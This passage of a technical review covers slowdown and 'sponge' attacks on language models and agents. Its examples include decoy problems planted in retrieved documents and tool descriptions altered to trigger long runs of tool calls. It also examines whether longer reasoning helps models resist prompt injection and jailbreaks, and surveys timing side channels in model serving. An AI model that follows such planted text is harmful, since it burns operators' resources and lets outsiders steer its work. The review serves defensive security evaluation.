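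Much of that range comes from the length limit. Suppose a model normally answers in 100 tokens, and a crafted prompt stops it from ever ending its answer. If the limit is 400 tokens, the model generates 400 and the amplification factor is 4. With the same model and prompt, a limit of 4,000 gives a factor of 40. The amplification factor for an attack of this kind can't exceed the limit divided by the normal length.

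Dong and colleagues tested two models, each under two limits. The lengths in the table include the prompt, which was 32 tokens for the attack and about the same for normal inputs.

| Model | Length limit | Normal length | Length under attack | Factor | Attacked outputs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samantha | 1,024 | 232 | 944 | 4.1 | 89% |
| Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 3,952 | 12.6 | 95% |
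| LLaMA-7B | 1,024 | 611 | 983 | 1.6 | 94% |
| LLaMA-7B | 2,048 | 758 | 1,818 | 2.4 | 84% |

For Samantha, the factor tripled when the output limit rose, although the attack reached the limit only slightly more often. LLaMA-7B's much lower factors don't show that it is more secure, because its normal outputs were already long. It had no extra training to give concise answers, and 39% of normal prompts reached the lower limit.

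The NMTSloth results follow the same pattern. The largest increases came from a translator with an output limit of 512 tokens, while the other two had limits of 200. When the attack changed three input tokens, the first translator ran about 40 times as many steps as normal. If nearly all its outputs reached the limit, a normal translation had about 13 tokens, and a limit of 200 would have reduced the increase to about 16 times. One of the translators with the lower limit ran 4.3 times as many steps as normal whether the attack changed two tokens or three, which suggests that its outputs could not get any longer.

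Output length also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. When Dong and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.7, Samantha's average output length under attack fell from 944 to 406 tokens. Outputs tended to be either short or close to the limit, so few were near the average. A tester should therefore report the limit, the normal length and the share of answers that reached the limit, along with the factor.

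Some published ratios compare output length with something other than the length of a normal answer. Gu and colleagues point out that the ratio of 287 reported for ReasoningBomb, an attack on reasoning models, is the output length divided by the length of the attacker's prompt.

### OverThink: extra reasoning with the same answer

Reasoning models generate reasoning tokens, often hidden from users, before they answer. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) made models generate more of these tokens by adding an unrelated but laborious problem, called a decoy, to documents that an application retrieves to answer a question, such as web pages. The model worked on the decoy in its reasoning and then answered the user's question. The attacker doesn't need to send the application any requests, and the application's operator may pay for the additional tokens.

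The table shows the results for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. FreshQA and SQuAD are sets of factual questions, and the other three tasks require reasoning about a story or a situation.

| Task | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Factor | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 100% → 100% |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 91% → 95% |
| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 34% → 30% |
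| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 56% → 64% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 74% → 72% |

The attack added between 6,360 and 7,280 reasoning tokens in every row, presumably because the decoy took about the same amount of work each time. The factor is highest for SQuAD because o1 normally uses very few reasoning tokens on those questions. The length limit doesn't explain these differences, since o1 generated more than 20,000 reasoning tokens on some other decoys.

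The decoy had a smaller effect on DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning tokens rose 20-fold on SQuAD but at most doubled on the three story tasks. All these figures, including the 46-fold increase, are token counts rather than measured delays.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. On FreshQA, Claude 3.7 generated about 1,700 reasoning tokens under attack, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, generated about 3,900. This comparison doesn't account for how much each model reasons without an attack. A model that reasons longer about everything would also generate more tokens under attack, without being any easier to distract.

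The claim that the attack preserves correct answers is mostly true. Kumar and colleagues ran nine models on the five tasks. Accuracy fell in 30 of the 45 comparisons, rose in 9 and stayed the same in 6, with an average drop of about 2 percentage points. The largest drop was from 80% to 66%, for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries. Each story task has about 50 questions, so this drop amounts to about seven answers and may be partly due to chance. But accuracy fell more than three times as often as it rose, which suggests that the attack also reduces it slightly.

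### Agents that take extra steps

An agent can waste work in more ways than a chatbot because it can write files, run programs and call other software. Kumar and colleagues put decoys into files that three coding agents read while working. The decoys multiplied reasoning tokens by up to 4.3 for Codex, 2.8 for Claude Code and 12.7 for OpenCode. The 12.7 figure is from the paper's table; its abstract gives a maximum of 17. The agents' programs still passed all their tests.

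Counting only reasoning tokens would understate the effect on Claude Code, whose output tokens rose from about 2,500 to 10,500, a factor of 4.2. Kumar and colleagues explain that coding agents wrote extra files to solve the decoys, so testers need to count that work as well.

An agent can also produce many answers even when the length of each one is limited. According to Gu and colleagues, *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) attacked agents by altering the descriptions of their tools. The altered descriptions led agents to make long series of tool calls that used more than 60,000 tokens for a single task. The cost per query rose by up to 658 times and energy use by 100 to 560 times, but the agents still completed their tasks.

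Suppose an agent may generate at most 4,000 tokens per turn. If it takes 30 turns of 2,000 tokens each, it generates 60,000 tokens without reaching that limit. Each new prompt also includes the earlier turns. If the server stores nothing between turns, the model has to process another 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 29) = 870,000 tokens of earlier text. To control the cost, an operator therefore needs a limit on the whole task.

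A small baseline probably also explains much of the factor of 658. If cost were proportional to the number of tokens, a 658-fold increase to 60,000 tokens would imply a normal run of about 90 tokens. This is a rough check, because the two figures may come from different runs. If a task normally took 6,000 tokens, reaching 60,000 would be only a 10-fold increase, although the attacked run would use the same amount of computation.

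### Poor cost control, often with correct answers

These attacks show a real weakness in cost control, because an outsider can decide how much computation an organisation pays for. The absolute increase in tokens is often more useful than the factor for judging how serious this weakness is. At $10 per million tokens, 7,000 extra reasoning tokens cost 7 cents. If an application reads an altered page 100,000 times a day, the attack costs the application's operator $7,000 a day, whether the normal answer takes 160 tokens or 1,300.

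The slowdown is much weaker evidence that an attacker can make the model answer wrongly. Chen and colleagues compared NMTSloth with four methods designed to find translation errors. Those methods changed average CPU latency by −11% to +20%, while NMTSloth increased it by up to 47 times by changing three tokens. A tester who looked only for large delays would therefore miss most inputs designed to cause wrong translations. Engorgio's prompts are largely meaningless and have no right answer, so its results don't measure accuracy.

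OverThink shows that untrusted text can redirect some of a model's work. In some tests the added text also asked for a trivial change to the result, such as different colours in a game, and the model made it. That gives the attacker slight control over the output, which is a reason to test for more harmful changes. But the evidence for this control is the altered output, not the number of reasoning tokens, so a tester has to compare the answers to find out whether the attacker can change anything important.

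Stricter limits keep costs down, but they can also cause failures. Kumar and colleagues note that a user who runs out of tokens may pay for an incomplete or empty answer. With a reasoning model, this can happen if the decoy uses up the whole allowance before the answer begins.

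## Does longer reasoning go with weaker or stronger resistance?

If the attacks that misled a reasoning model were usually the ones that made it reason for a long time, a slow answer would be a sign that the model may have been misled, as well as that the answer was more expensive to produce. Researchers have mostly tested this by counting reasoning tokens instead of seconds. The attacks they test are meant to make the model give a wrong answer or break a rule, while OverThink is meant only to lengthen its reasoning.

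### Giving a model longer to reason

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they reason for longer. They varied the reasoning effort they requested and gave the models no extra training against the attacks.

The simplest tasks were arithmetic. The model had to work out a sum such as 74 + 98 and was told to ignore a marked block of text in the prompt. The attacker could write anything in that block and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus 1, or seven times the right answer. In other tasks, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions, follow one of OpenAI's rules for its models, refuse harmful requests, or classify altered images.

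Some attacks filled the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour. Others used a second language model to revise the attack based on each failure, up to 25 times. In the most powerful attacks, the attacker had access to the target model's internals and optimised the numbers that represent words in the prompt.

On the arithmetic tasks, attacks of a given strength generally succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and many success rates fell towards zero. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

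Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort without knowing which level they faced. The testers found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the team then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Requested level of effort | Prompts from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
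| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest. The small differences in attempts between the three middle levels probably mean little, because each average comes from only 20 successes.

One of several exceptions was harmful requests, where the automated attacker kept succeeding within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity, since some of the information is harmless in other contexts and the attacker could rephrase the request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule, but it doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity.

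*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered images also fooled o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts pictures, 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of effort.

In some arithmetic tests, the attacker's success rate rose before it fell as the model reasoned more. To answer with seven times the right answer, a model first has to work out the right answer, so a model that barely reasons may fail to do what the attacker wants. So a low success rate at the lowest reasoning setting isn't always a sign of resistance.

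### The longest runs at a fixed setting

Requesting more effort changes the average length of the reasoning, but the length still varies from prompt to prompt. Zaremba and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they compared prompts at the same requested level: at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of instances with the longest reasoning than on instances with reasoning of median length. The extra reasoning was often unproductive, as if the model were stuck in a loop.

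Both findings can be true at once. The invented table below shows 1,000 attacks at each of three settings.

| Requested effort | Typical reasoning | Successes among the other 950 runs | Reasoning in the longest 50 runs | Successes among the longest 50 | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 tokens | 380 (40%) | 1,500 tokens | 20 (40%) | 40% |
| Medium | 2,000 tokens | 95 (10%) | 6,000 tokens | 15 (30%) | 11% |
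| High | 8,000 tokens | 19 (2%) | 24,000 tokens | 6 (12%) | 2.5% |

Raising the effort from low to high cuts the overall attack success rate from 40% to 2.5%. But at medium effort, attacks are three times as likely to succeed in the longest runs as in the others. A 6,000-token run is a bad sign at medium effort, while an 8,000-token run is normal and fairly safe at high effort, so no single length cut-off would work at both settings.

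Only the comparison between effort settings is an experiment, because the researchers chose the effort. At a fixed setting, something about the prompt, such as a difficult underlying task, may cause both the long reasoning and the failure. So the result for the longest runs doesn't imply that cutting them short would make the model safer. In the invented example, an operator who reduced the effort from high to medium to avoid long runs would let through more than four times as many attacks.

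Reasoning length would also be a poor way to detect successful attacks. At medium effort, flagging the 50 longest runs would catch only 15 of the 110 successful attacks, and the other 35 flagged runs would be attacks the model resisted. Harmless prompts that take a long time would add more false alarms.

All the prompts in that comparison contained an attack, so the comparison doesn't show whether attacked prompts take longer than harmless ones. Zaremba and colleagues checked this separately and found that the attack didn't significantly change how much the model reasoned in most cases, and led to longer reasoning in some. One attack was designed to shorten the reasoning, which made o1-mini in particular easier to mislead. The researchers suggest monitoring for unusually short reasoning, which a tester who looks only for slow answers would miss. Such a tester would also miss the wrong answers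 of the image classifier ResNet-56, which came early.

### Newer and open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison between settings on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they cut off the reasoning and asked for the final answer, and if it tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" so that it would continue. The table gives approximate results for the models they use as examples.

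| What the model should do | Model | Success with 100 tokens | Success with 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions hidden in data | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Keep a secret that is in its prompt | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Refuse harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Keep the attacker's intended content out of its reasoning | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | below 20% |

The first three rows resemble OpenAI's results, including the lack of improvement on harmful requests. Wu and colleagues think the gains came mainly from prompts that told the model what to ignore or protect, because longer reasoning gave it more chance to notice and apply those instructions. A budget of 100 tokens may also stop a model before it has done much reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from raising such a low limit.

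The last row goes the other way because it measures something different. A run counts as a failure if the unwanted text appears anywhere in the reasoning, even if the final answer is fine. Every additional token is another chance for this to happen. If each token has a probability *p* of completing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *L* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Real tokens don't all carry the same risk, but the formula shows how a small risk per token can add up over a long output.

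How much this matters depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues note that someone who plants instructions usually wants to change the final output, so a lapse in the reasoning does less harm. But a secret that appears in the reasoning is leaked if the attacker can read that reasoning. Agents that can use tools while they reason are also at risk, even when nobody can read their reasoning. In a simulated test, a Phi-4 reasoning model avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with a budget of 8,000.

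McDonald and colleagues suggest that the results on images are weak because extra computation helps mainly when training has already made a model somewhat resistant. They reason that a model has to understand an altered input before it can apply any rule to it. They tested three models that accept images and text and had received different amounts of training on attacked images. The attacker altered an image to make the model produce a chosen sentence, and the researchers added an instruction to disregard any text in the image. They scored resistance by how far the attacker remained from the goal, with higher scores meaning better resistance. The instruction raised the most resistant model's score from 12.4 to 21.1, hardly changed the middle model's, and made the least resistant model easier to attack.

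McDonald and colleagues found that longer reasoning gave InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that accepts images, little extra resistance to attacks until they trained its image-processing part to withstand them. After that training, longer reasoning helped considerably.

Evidence from commercial models is weaker. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules. It calls the evidence on reasoning inconclusive. Switching on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant, while longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini.

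Later figures for Anthropic's models also show small differences between results with and without "extended thinking", the company's name for a mode with longer reasoning. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*; *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page that reproduces some of the company's later results; and VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Lower percentages are better.

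| Model | What the percentage measures | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Harmful answers to requests that break the rules | 1.55% | 0.94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Successful attacks on an agent operating a computer | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Mythos Preview | The same | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 | Successful attacks on a browser agent with safeguards | 0% | 0.5% |

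Results are slightly better with extended thinking in three rows and slightly worse in two. For Opus 4.1, the margins of error overlap. The choice of model matters far more here, since Mythos Preview's rates are about one-fortieth of Opus 4.6's with or without extended thinking.

Longer reasoning can also weaken resistance. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning in Qwen-Flash raised the success rate of planted instructions in nearly all the scenarios tested. The paper attributes this to reasoning making the model better at carrying out the attacker's task but no better at recognising an attack. The result resembles the arithmetic attacks that worked only if the model could multiply by seven, except that Zaremba and colleagues saw the success rate of those attacks fall again with enough reasoning.

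*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) examines when an agent decides whether to follow a planted instruction. The researchers continued the same run many times and estimated how much of the variation in outcomes was already fixed when the agent read the instruction. Switching on reasoning lowered that share by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the outcome depended more on what happened during the reasoning. The agent discussed the instruction early on in most runs that ended in compliance, but also in nearly half of those where it resisted. If dealing with the conflicting instruction takes extra reasoning, a long run could end in compliance or resistance.

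That study also shows how a measure of resistance can hide an availability problem. For two of the models, it counts runs that used up their token budget as not complying. An agent that reasons until it runs out of tokens hasn't followed the attacker's instruction, but it hasn't done the user's task either.

### Long reasoning as a sign of uncertainty

There is better evidence that long reasoning goes with mistakes on ordinary questions. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested six reasoning models on ten sets of questions, mostly factual. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has longer reasoning than a randomly chosen right one. At 50%, length is no better than a coin toss at telling wrong answers from right ones, and at 100% it separates them perfectly.

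For OpenThinker2-32B, the average was 73%, ranging from 62% to 81% across the ten sets. That is about as good as asking the model how confident it is, and adding the two signals together usually worked better than using either alone. Length was still informative when Devic and colleagues compared only maths questions of similar difficulty, though it worked less well on questions that the models mostly got wrong. All six models came from the Qwen family.

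Averages can exaggerate the difference in reasoning length between right and wrong answers. In one experiment, Devic and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model with a common method for teaching reasoning. On a set of trivia questions, its reasoning averaged 2,846 characters for wrong answers and 795 for right ones. The medians were much closer, at 836 and 631. A few very long runs accounted for most of the gap between the averages.

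*U-Space* (2026) found a similar overlap. On four sets of questions, the median reasoning length for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that for right ones, but many right answers had longer reasoning than many wrong ones. It concludes that length is useful for groups of answers but not enough to judge a single one.

The pattern also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to a set of maths problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93% right in the third and fourth shortest groups, but 62% in the second longest and 44% in the longest. Qwen3 normally reasons at great length, and its accuracy hardly depended on how long its answers were. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign of trouble in one model and ordinary behaviour in another.

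Changing the questions can cause the same problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports scores of 84–93% for length on one set of maths problems across eight models. The scores fell by 8 to 22 percentage points on a set of questions the researchers hadn't fitted the signal to. Length transferred worst of all the signals they measured. A tester who sets an alarm using maths problems can't assume it will work on legal questions.

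The same paper disputes Devic and colleagues' claim that length becomes informative only after a model has had training in reasoning. On its maths problems, the average score was 87% for reasoning models and 88% for the others. The paper argues that the task matters more than the training, because length can be informative only if answers vary a good deal in length.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning length reflects a model's confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that models accepting both images and text were less confident after longer reasoning. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent relationship between changes in length and changes in confidence.

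The main limitation for a security tester is that these studies use ordinary questions. A model can reason for a long time about an obscure medical question and get it wrong without having been attacked, and a successful attack may still produce a high-confidence answer. Unusually long reasoning is sometimes a good reason to check an answer, but it is much weaker evidence that somebody has tampered with the input.

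### Survival in seconds and survival in queries

When a tester compares different models, measuring resistance in seconds can make a slow model look secure. In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) used survival analysis to estimate how long an image classifier lasts under attack before it gives a wrong answer. Doctors and engineers use the same method to estimate how long a patient will live or a machine part will last.

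Meyers and colleagues ran six attacks on versions of ResNet with 18 to 152 layers, using three sets of small images and four simple defences. They defined the failure rate as wrong classifications divided by time taken. Deeper networks withstood attack slightly longer, but query time explained more of this gain than depth did. They conclude that the deeper networks' advantage comes mostly from being slow, and that ResNet is "hopelessly insecure" against even simple attacks by someone with full access.

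Suppose an attack needs 40 queries to fool either of two classifiers. The first takes 5 milliseconds per query and the second takes 20. If we ignore the attacker's other computation, the attack takes 0.2 seconds on the first and 0.8 seconds on the second. Measured by time, the second looks four times as robust. Adding a 15-millisecond pause per query to the first would make it look as robust as the second, and moving the second to a faster GPU would make it look less robust, but the attack would still need 40 queries in each case.

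Query counts can be compared fairly only between attacks of the same kind, because an attacker with full access can learn much more from each query than one who sees only the final label. Slow responses can hinder an attacker working against a live service, but they do little against one who has a copy of the model and can run many queries at once. An operator could get the same protection from any fast model by limiting how often each user can send requests.

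Meyers and colleagues also compared survival time with training time. They treat a model as broken if attacking it takes less time than training it, after adjusting for the number of images. By this measure, the smallest network, ResNet-18, tended to do better than the larger ones, because training time grew much faster with depth than survival time did.

The same distortion could easily affect tests of reasoning models. In OpenAI's human tests, a successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of effort and 22.6 at the highest, about twice as many. If each answer took 10 seconds at the lowest level and 50 at the highest, the attacks would take 110 and 1,130 seconds. The highest level would then appear about ten times as resistant, mostly because each answer took longer.

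The measured success rate of an attack depends on how many attempts the test allows. In the Gray Swan competition's follow-up tests, models broke 20% to 60% of the rules tested after one attempt, and most broke close to 100% after ten. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer with extended thinking and no safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would reach about 86% after ten. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack while others resisted many attempts, a difference that a single-attempt rate doesn't show.

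Newer models do better on such counts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The figures don't measure response time, so they would be just as comparable if one model took twice as long to answer.

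## What variable timing reveals to an attacker

A timing side channel can leak information even when responses are quick, provided that their times differ consistently. If a service takes 100 milliseconds to answer medical questions and 103 to answer legal ones, an attacker who measures the time can tell which kind a user asked. Response times that vary randomly between 1 and 30 seconds reveal nothing about the question.

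Noise makes small differences harder to see, but an observer who can repeat the measurement can average out the noise. Suppose single timings typically vary by 10 milliseconds either way. From one timing, the observer can't distinguish 100 milliseconds from 103. The average of 400 timings varies by only 10 ÷ √400 = 0.5 milliseconds, which makes the 3-millisecond gap obvious.

### Time as a guide to wrong answers

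In *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021) used tiny timing differences to make image classifiers give wrong answers. They ran small networks on microcontrollers, cheap low-power chips that process the units of a network one after another. In their main network, an activated unit (one with a positive result) took two clock cycles longer than one that ReLU set to zero, so the total time rose with the number of activated units.

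In their simulations, activating extra units tended to lower the network's confidence in the right label. The attack therefore favoured small changes to the image that made inference take longer, without using the network's weights or confidence scores. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, it needed an average change of 0.16 per pixel to cause an error, compared with 0.35 for random noise. One example took about 4,700 queries, whereas earlier attacks that used only the label needed at least 23,000.

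To check the cause, Nakai and colleagues added two do-nothing instructions to the faster path, so that every unit took the same time. In a test with one image of each digit, the average change needed rose from 0.135 to 0.38, which was worse than the 0.27 for random noise. This is good evidence that the timing of the activation function made the attack work. The extra instructions added at most 2 microseconds, or 0.001% of the processing time, so the signal was far too small for a slowdown test to detect. Surprisingly, the attack could use this signal even though the timings came from a Python program on a computer connected to the chip by a serial link. The attack also made too few queries to include repeated measurements, so an independent replication would be valuable.

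With sigmoid, another common activation function, activated units take less time, so the useful changes were the ones that made the network faster. A tester looking for slow responses would have missed them.

The link between time and activated units also depends on the hardware. The attack did no better than random noise on a Jetson Nano GPU or a Coral Edge TPU, probably because these chips process many units at once. Nakai and colleagues expect the leak to return on chips that skip multiplications by zero. Timing can also differ on the same type of processor when the code is different. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, used an ARM Cortex-M4, as Nakai and colleagues did for their digit classifier. In the 2026 study, the compiler turned ReLU into branch-free instructions that took about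 12 cycles whatever the input.

### Confidence scores that a detector doesn't publish

Larger machines can leak information through the processing steps around the neural network. In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied YOLOv3, an older object detector. Its neural network took the same time regardless of how many objects a picture contained, but non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicate boxes, took longer when it received more boxes. For pictures of a single object, the rank correlation between NMS time and the number of boxes was 0.83, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. The correlation was only slightly lower when Biton and colleagues estimated NMS time from outside, over a network connection.

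When the network is more confident about an object, more of its boxes pass the threshold and NMS takes longer. An attacker can therefore use the time as a partial substitute for confidence scores, which some services hide to make attacks harder. Biton and colleagues used timing to make objects disappear from the detector's output, again by favouring changes that shortened the run. On 280 photographs, this required smaller changes than a simplified version of their attack that used only whether the detector had found the object. They didn't compare it with the best existing attacks that use only outputs, so the result doesn't show how much timing would add to those.

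Timing also gave some evidence of whether a detector had trained on a set of photographs. Biton and colleagues trained a detector on 2,000 photographs, then timed it on those and 2,000 others, tiling each picture to enlarge the differences in time. The estimated NMS time was at least 75 seconds for 6.8% of the training photographs and 2.9% of the others. One slow photograph is weak evidence, but among 1,000 photographs an observer would expect about 68 slow ones if the detector had trained on them and 29 if it hadn't. Biton and colleagues chose the 75-second cut-off after looking at these timings, so the gap might be smaller for new photographs.

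A 75-second NMS step is also extremely slow. On the modern GPUs described earlier, NMS takes a few milliseconds, and a few extra boxes barely change that, so the same leak would be much harder to measure.

### Fast answers that reveal the input

Neural networks that save work on easy inputs can reveal information about what a user sent through the time they take to reply. In *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (2024), Akinsanya and Brennan tested six kinds, including networks with early exits and networks that skip blocks of layers. They assumed an attacker on the same computer network as the user, who can't read the encrypted traffic but can time the replies. They trained a small model to guess a property of the input from the time alone, and grouped the times to see whether some revealed more than others. The table shows how often the guesses were right for photographs of benign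 and malignant skin moles, where chance is 50%.

| Network | Work per image | All images | Most revealing group of times | Share of images in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | fixed | 47% | 47% | 100% |
| ResNet-110 | fixed | 47% | 47% | 100% |
| SkipNet | varies | 55% | 77% | 10% |
| MSDNet | varies | 68% | 89% | 21% |
| Branchy-AlexNet | varies | 70% | 83% | 27% |
| RANet | varies | 72% | 95% | 23% |

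In the last three networks, the fastest answers revealed the most. The early classifiers had learned to recognise benign moles more easily than malignant ones, so a fast answer usually meant a benign mole.

The paper's most striking figure is a 9.89-fold improvement over chance for BlockDrop, a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, but it applies only to a group containing less than 5% of the photographs. Across all the photographs, the attacker's guesses were right 26% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

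Akinsanya and Brennan repeated some tests over the public internet, with a server about 700 miles away. Accuracy fell from 95% to 86% for RANet's most revealing group, and from 99% to 76% for BlockDrop's. These figures probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice, because each timing was an average of five or ten runs on the same image, and a real user normally sends an image once. The observer also has to know when the user sends it, and the server has to handle requests one at a time.

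Akinsanya and Brennan also tested whether inference time reveals that somebody has altered an image to fool the network. They expected altered images to use more blocks and take longer. Guesses based on inference time were 63% accurate for BlockDrop and 57% for SkipNet, compared with 50% for chance. Inference time therefore carries some information about this kind of attack, but not enough to judge most single images.

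### Which question did the user ask?

Many services speed up language models with speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts the draft, several tokens arrive almost at once, but if it rejects an early token, most of the draft has to be redone. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than unpredictable text, so the timing of an answer's tokens depends on its content.

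Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, measured the timing of encrypted traffic. On open-source systems with speculative decoding or similar methods, they could tell conversations about medical symptoms from conversations about programming 89.5–99.8% of the time after ten messages. They could also tell, with 94.7% accuracy, which of two known prompts a user had sent to GPT-3.5.

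A comparison of GPT-4 versions shows that a faster model can leak more information. The June 2023 version took as long on easy requests as on hard ones. The April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy requests, and the attack worked better on it. Timing patterns can also go out of date. Those recorded for GPT-3.5 on the first day became useless after about a month, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

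Speculative decoding can leak information about a prompt through packet sizes alone, because a step that produces more tokens sends a larger packet. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had sent to a remote server. With little randomness in the model's choice of words, they identified the right question from packet sizes 77.6% of the time. Using the time between packets, they succeeded only 14.4% of the time, and 6.4% when they simulated a busy server. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time, so timing alone did reveal something, but much less than might be expected from Carlini and Nasr's results, which came from the far easier task of choosing between two prompts.

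### Making the time constant

Programmers of cryptographic software have dealt with timing leaks for decades. They usually prevent them with constant-time execution, in which the program performs the same sequence of operations whatever the secret is. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) gives the standard rule that no branch or memory access may depend on a secret value.

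Tyvodar and colleagues applied this approach to activation functions. Without protection, ReLU took about 12 cycles, sigmoid about 221 and tanh about 403, so an observer could tell which one a network used. The protected versions all took exactly 88 cycles on every input tested. ReLU became about seven times slower, while sigmoid and tanh became faster because the researchers replaced them with close approximations.

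Random delays are a weaker defence because an observer can average them out. Tyvodar and colleagues added delays that made the three functions look alike in a plot, with average times of 10.0, 12.4 and 14.5 microseconds and a spread of about 4.5 around each. After roughly 2,000 measurements, a statistical test still identified the right function.

Constant time adds more computation when a system normally saves more work. Two extra cycles per unit make almost no difference. An early-exit network would have to run every layer for every image, which for the VGG-16 network in the DeepSloth tests would mean about four times the usual computation. Biton and colleagues consider constant time impractical for NMS, since the worst case in their setup could take minutes or hours. They see more promise in detectors that don't use NMS.

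A language service can hide the timing of its tokens without always running the model at its slowest speed. Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a fixed rate, with empty messages when no token is ready. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds adds almost no delay but increases network traffic by 50–300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds keeps the extra traffic below 10% but delays each token by 4–13 milliseconds. The messages must also be the same size. Wei and colleagues found that padding every packet to a fixed size reduced their attack's accuracy to chance but made the content of each packet 230 times larger.

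A program that always uses the same number of cycles can still vary in running time. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) explains that some data makes a processor draw more power, and a processor that reaches its power limit lowers its clock speed. A billion cycles take 0.50 seconds at 2 gigahertz but 0.53 seconds at 1.9. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes Hertzbleed, an attack that used this effect to recover complete cryptographic keys remotely. Tyvodar and colleagues warn that some compiler optimisations may put back the branches a programmer has removed.

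Constant inference time also hides only the input, not which network is running. If a network takes exactly 40 milliseconds on every picture, its timing reveals nothing about the picture, but an attacker can still rule out networks that take 10 milliseconds. Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing the Invisible*, identified which of 27 publicly available image networks a service was using with 88.8% accuracy and fewer than 20 queries. They combined the labels the service gave to adversarial images with its inference time, which differs between networks.

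### Why a slowdown test can miss a leak

A slowdown test compares crafted inputs with harmless ones, but a test for leaks has to compare harmless inputs with each other, such as images of benign and malignant moles, and check whether an observer can tell them apart from their inference times better than chance. The amplification factor can't show this because it replaces all the harmless times with their median. The table below shows three invented mole classifiers whose times hardly vary within each column.

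| Classifier | Benign mole | Malignant mole | Slowest crafted image | Amplification factor | What the time reveals about a patient's mole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 ms | 110 ms | 112 ms | 1.07 | whether it is benign |
| B | 100 ms | 100 ms | 900 ms | 9 | nothing |
| C | 900 ms | 900 ms | 900 ms | 1 | nothing |

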